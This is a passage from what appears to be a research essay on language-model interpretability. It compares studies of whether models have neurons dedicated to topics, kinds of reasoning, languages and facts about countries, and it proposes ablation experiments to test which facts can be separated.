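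The categories also differ. Academic subjects divide questions by topic, whereas Han and colleagues' domains divide them by the kind of processing they need. A biomedical exam question and a question about economics may both need recall, arithmetic and an understanding of causes. A model could easily have separate neurons for kinds of processing without having any for topics. Model size is another possible cause, since Han and colleagues' smallest model is more than three times as large as Armstrong and colleagues' largest.

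The measured effects also differ less than the conclusions suggest. Disrupting neurons for physical or social reasoning did about four times as much damage within the domain as outside it, compared with up to 2.4 times for academic subjects. Both are far from the near-complete separation of Chinese and English.

The two explanations do conflict, however. Armstrong and colleagues claim that dedicated neurons form only where the training data uses different tokens. Stories about people's feelings and descriptions of floating objects differ in vocabulary, but both are ordinary English, so this claim gives little reason to expect a model to separate social from physical reasoning. Han and colleagues suggest that separation keeps different computations from interfering with each other, both when the model processes text and when it learns. Applying both selection methods to the same models and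 tasks would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### From broad domains to countries and relations

Neither study tests whether a model has separate neurons for China and for capital cities. Han and colleagues' closest test is a category task, in which the model has to continue a list of sapphires and similar stones with "gems". They class it as a language task and do not compare it with other relations.

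If dedicated neurons form only where the tokens differ, we should expect few that serve only one country, because sentences about China's capital and Nigeria's capital share most of their words. If separation instead depends on the kind of processing, neurons might be specific to relations that need different computations, such as antonyms and capitals. It is less clear that capitals and currencies would have separate neurons, because both involve recalling a fact about a country. Liu and colleagues found that similar relations often share many relation neurons, which is at least compatible with this.

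Han and colleagues' method would be easy to apply to the grid of countries and relations. Researchers would build pairs of prompts that differ only in the country, and other pairs that differ only in the relation, then select the neurons that matter for each cell. Disrupting the neurons for China's capital should also damage other facts about China if the network has a part for China, and facts about other countries' capitals if it has a part for capital cities. If the disruption damages only the fact about China's capital, the facts are stored more like entries in a lookup table. Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest that the test should cover several question formats.

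The specific effects of Deng and colleagues' components are compatible with a lack of dedicated neurons, because the model can build a sparse-autoencoder feature from many neurons that also do other things. Removing the feature while the model runs can suppress facts about China without affecting facts about Nigeria, even if deleting neurons could not produce the same result. Countries may therefore be separable in the activations but not in the weights, where a fact must be separable to be deleted permanently.

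In both studies, output language is the relation most likely to be removable separately. Language components in Gemma's later layers control the output language of a translation, and Armstrong and colleagues found the neurons for Spanish and Chinese concentrated in the final layers of all three of their models. But they tested how well the models predict text in a language, which involves both reading and writing it, so their results don't show whether the neurons are specific to output. Removing the Spanish neurons while a model translates from English into Spanish, and then from Spanish into English, would test this.
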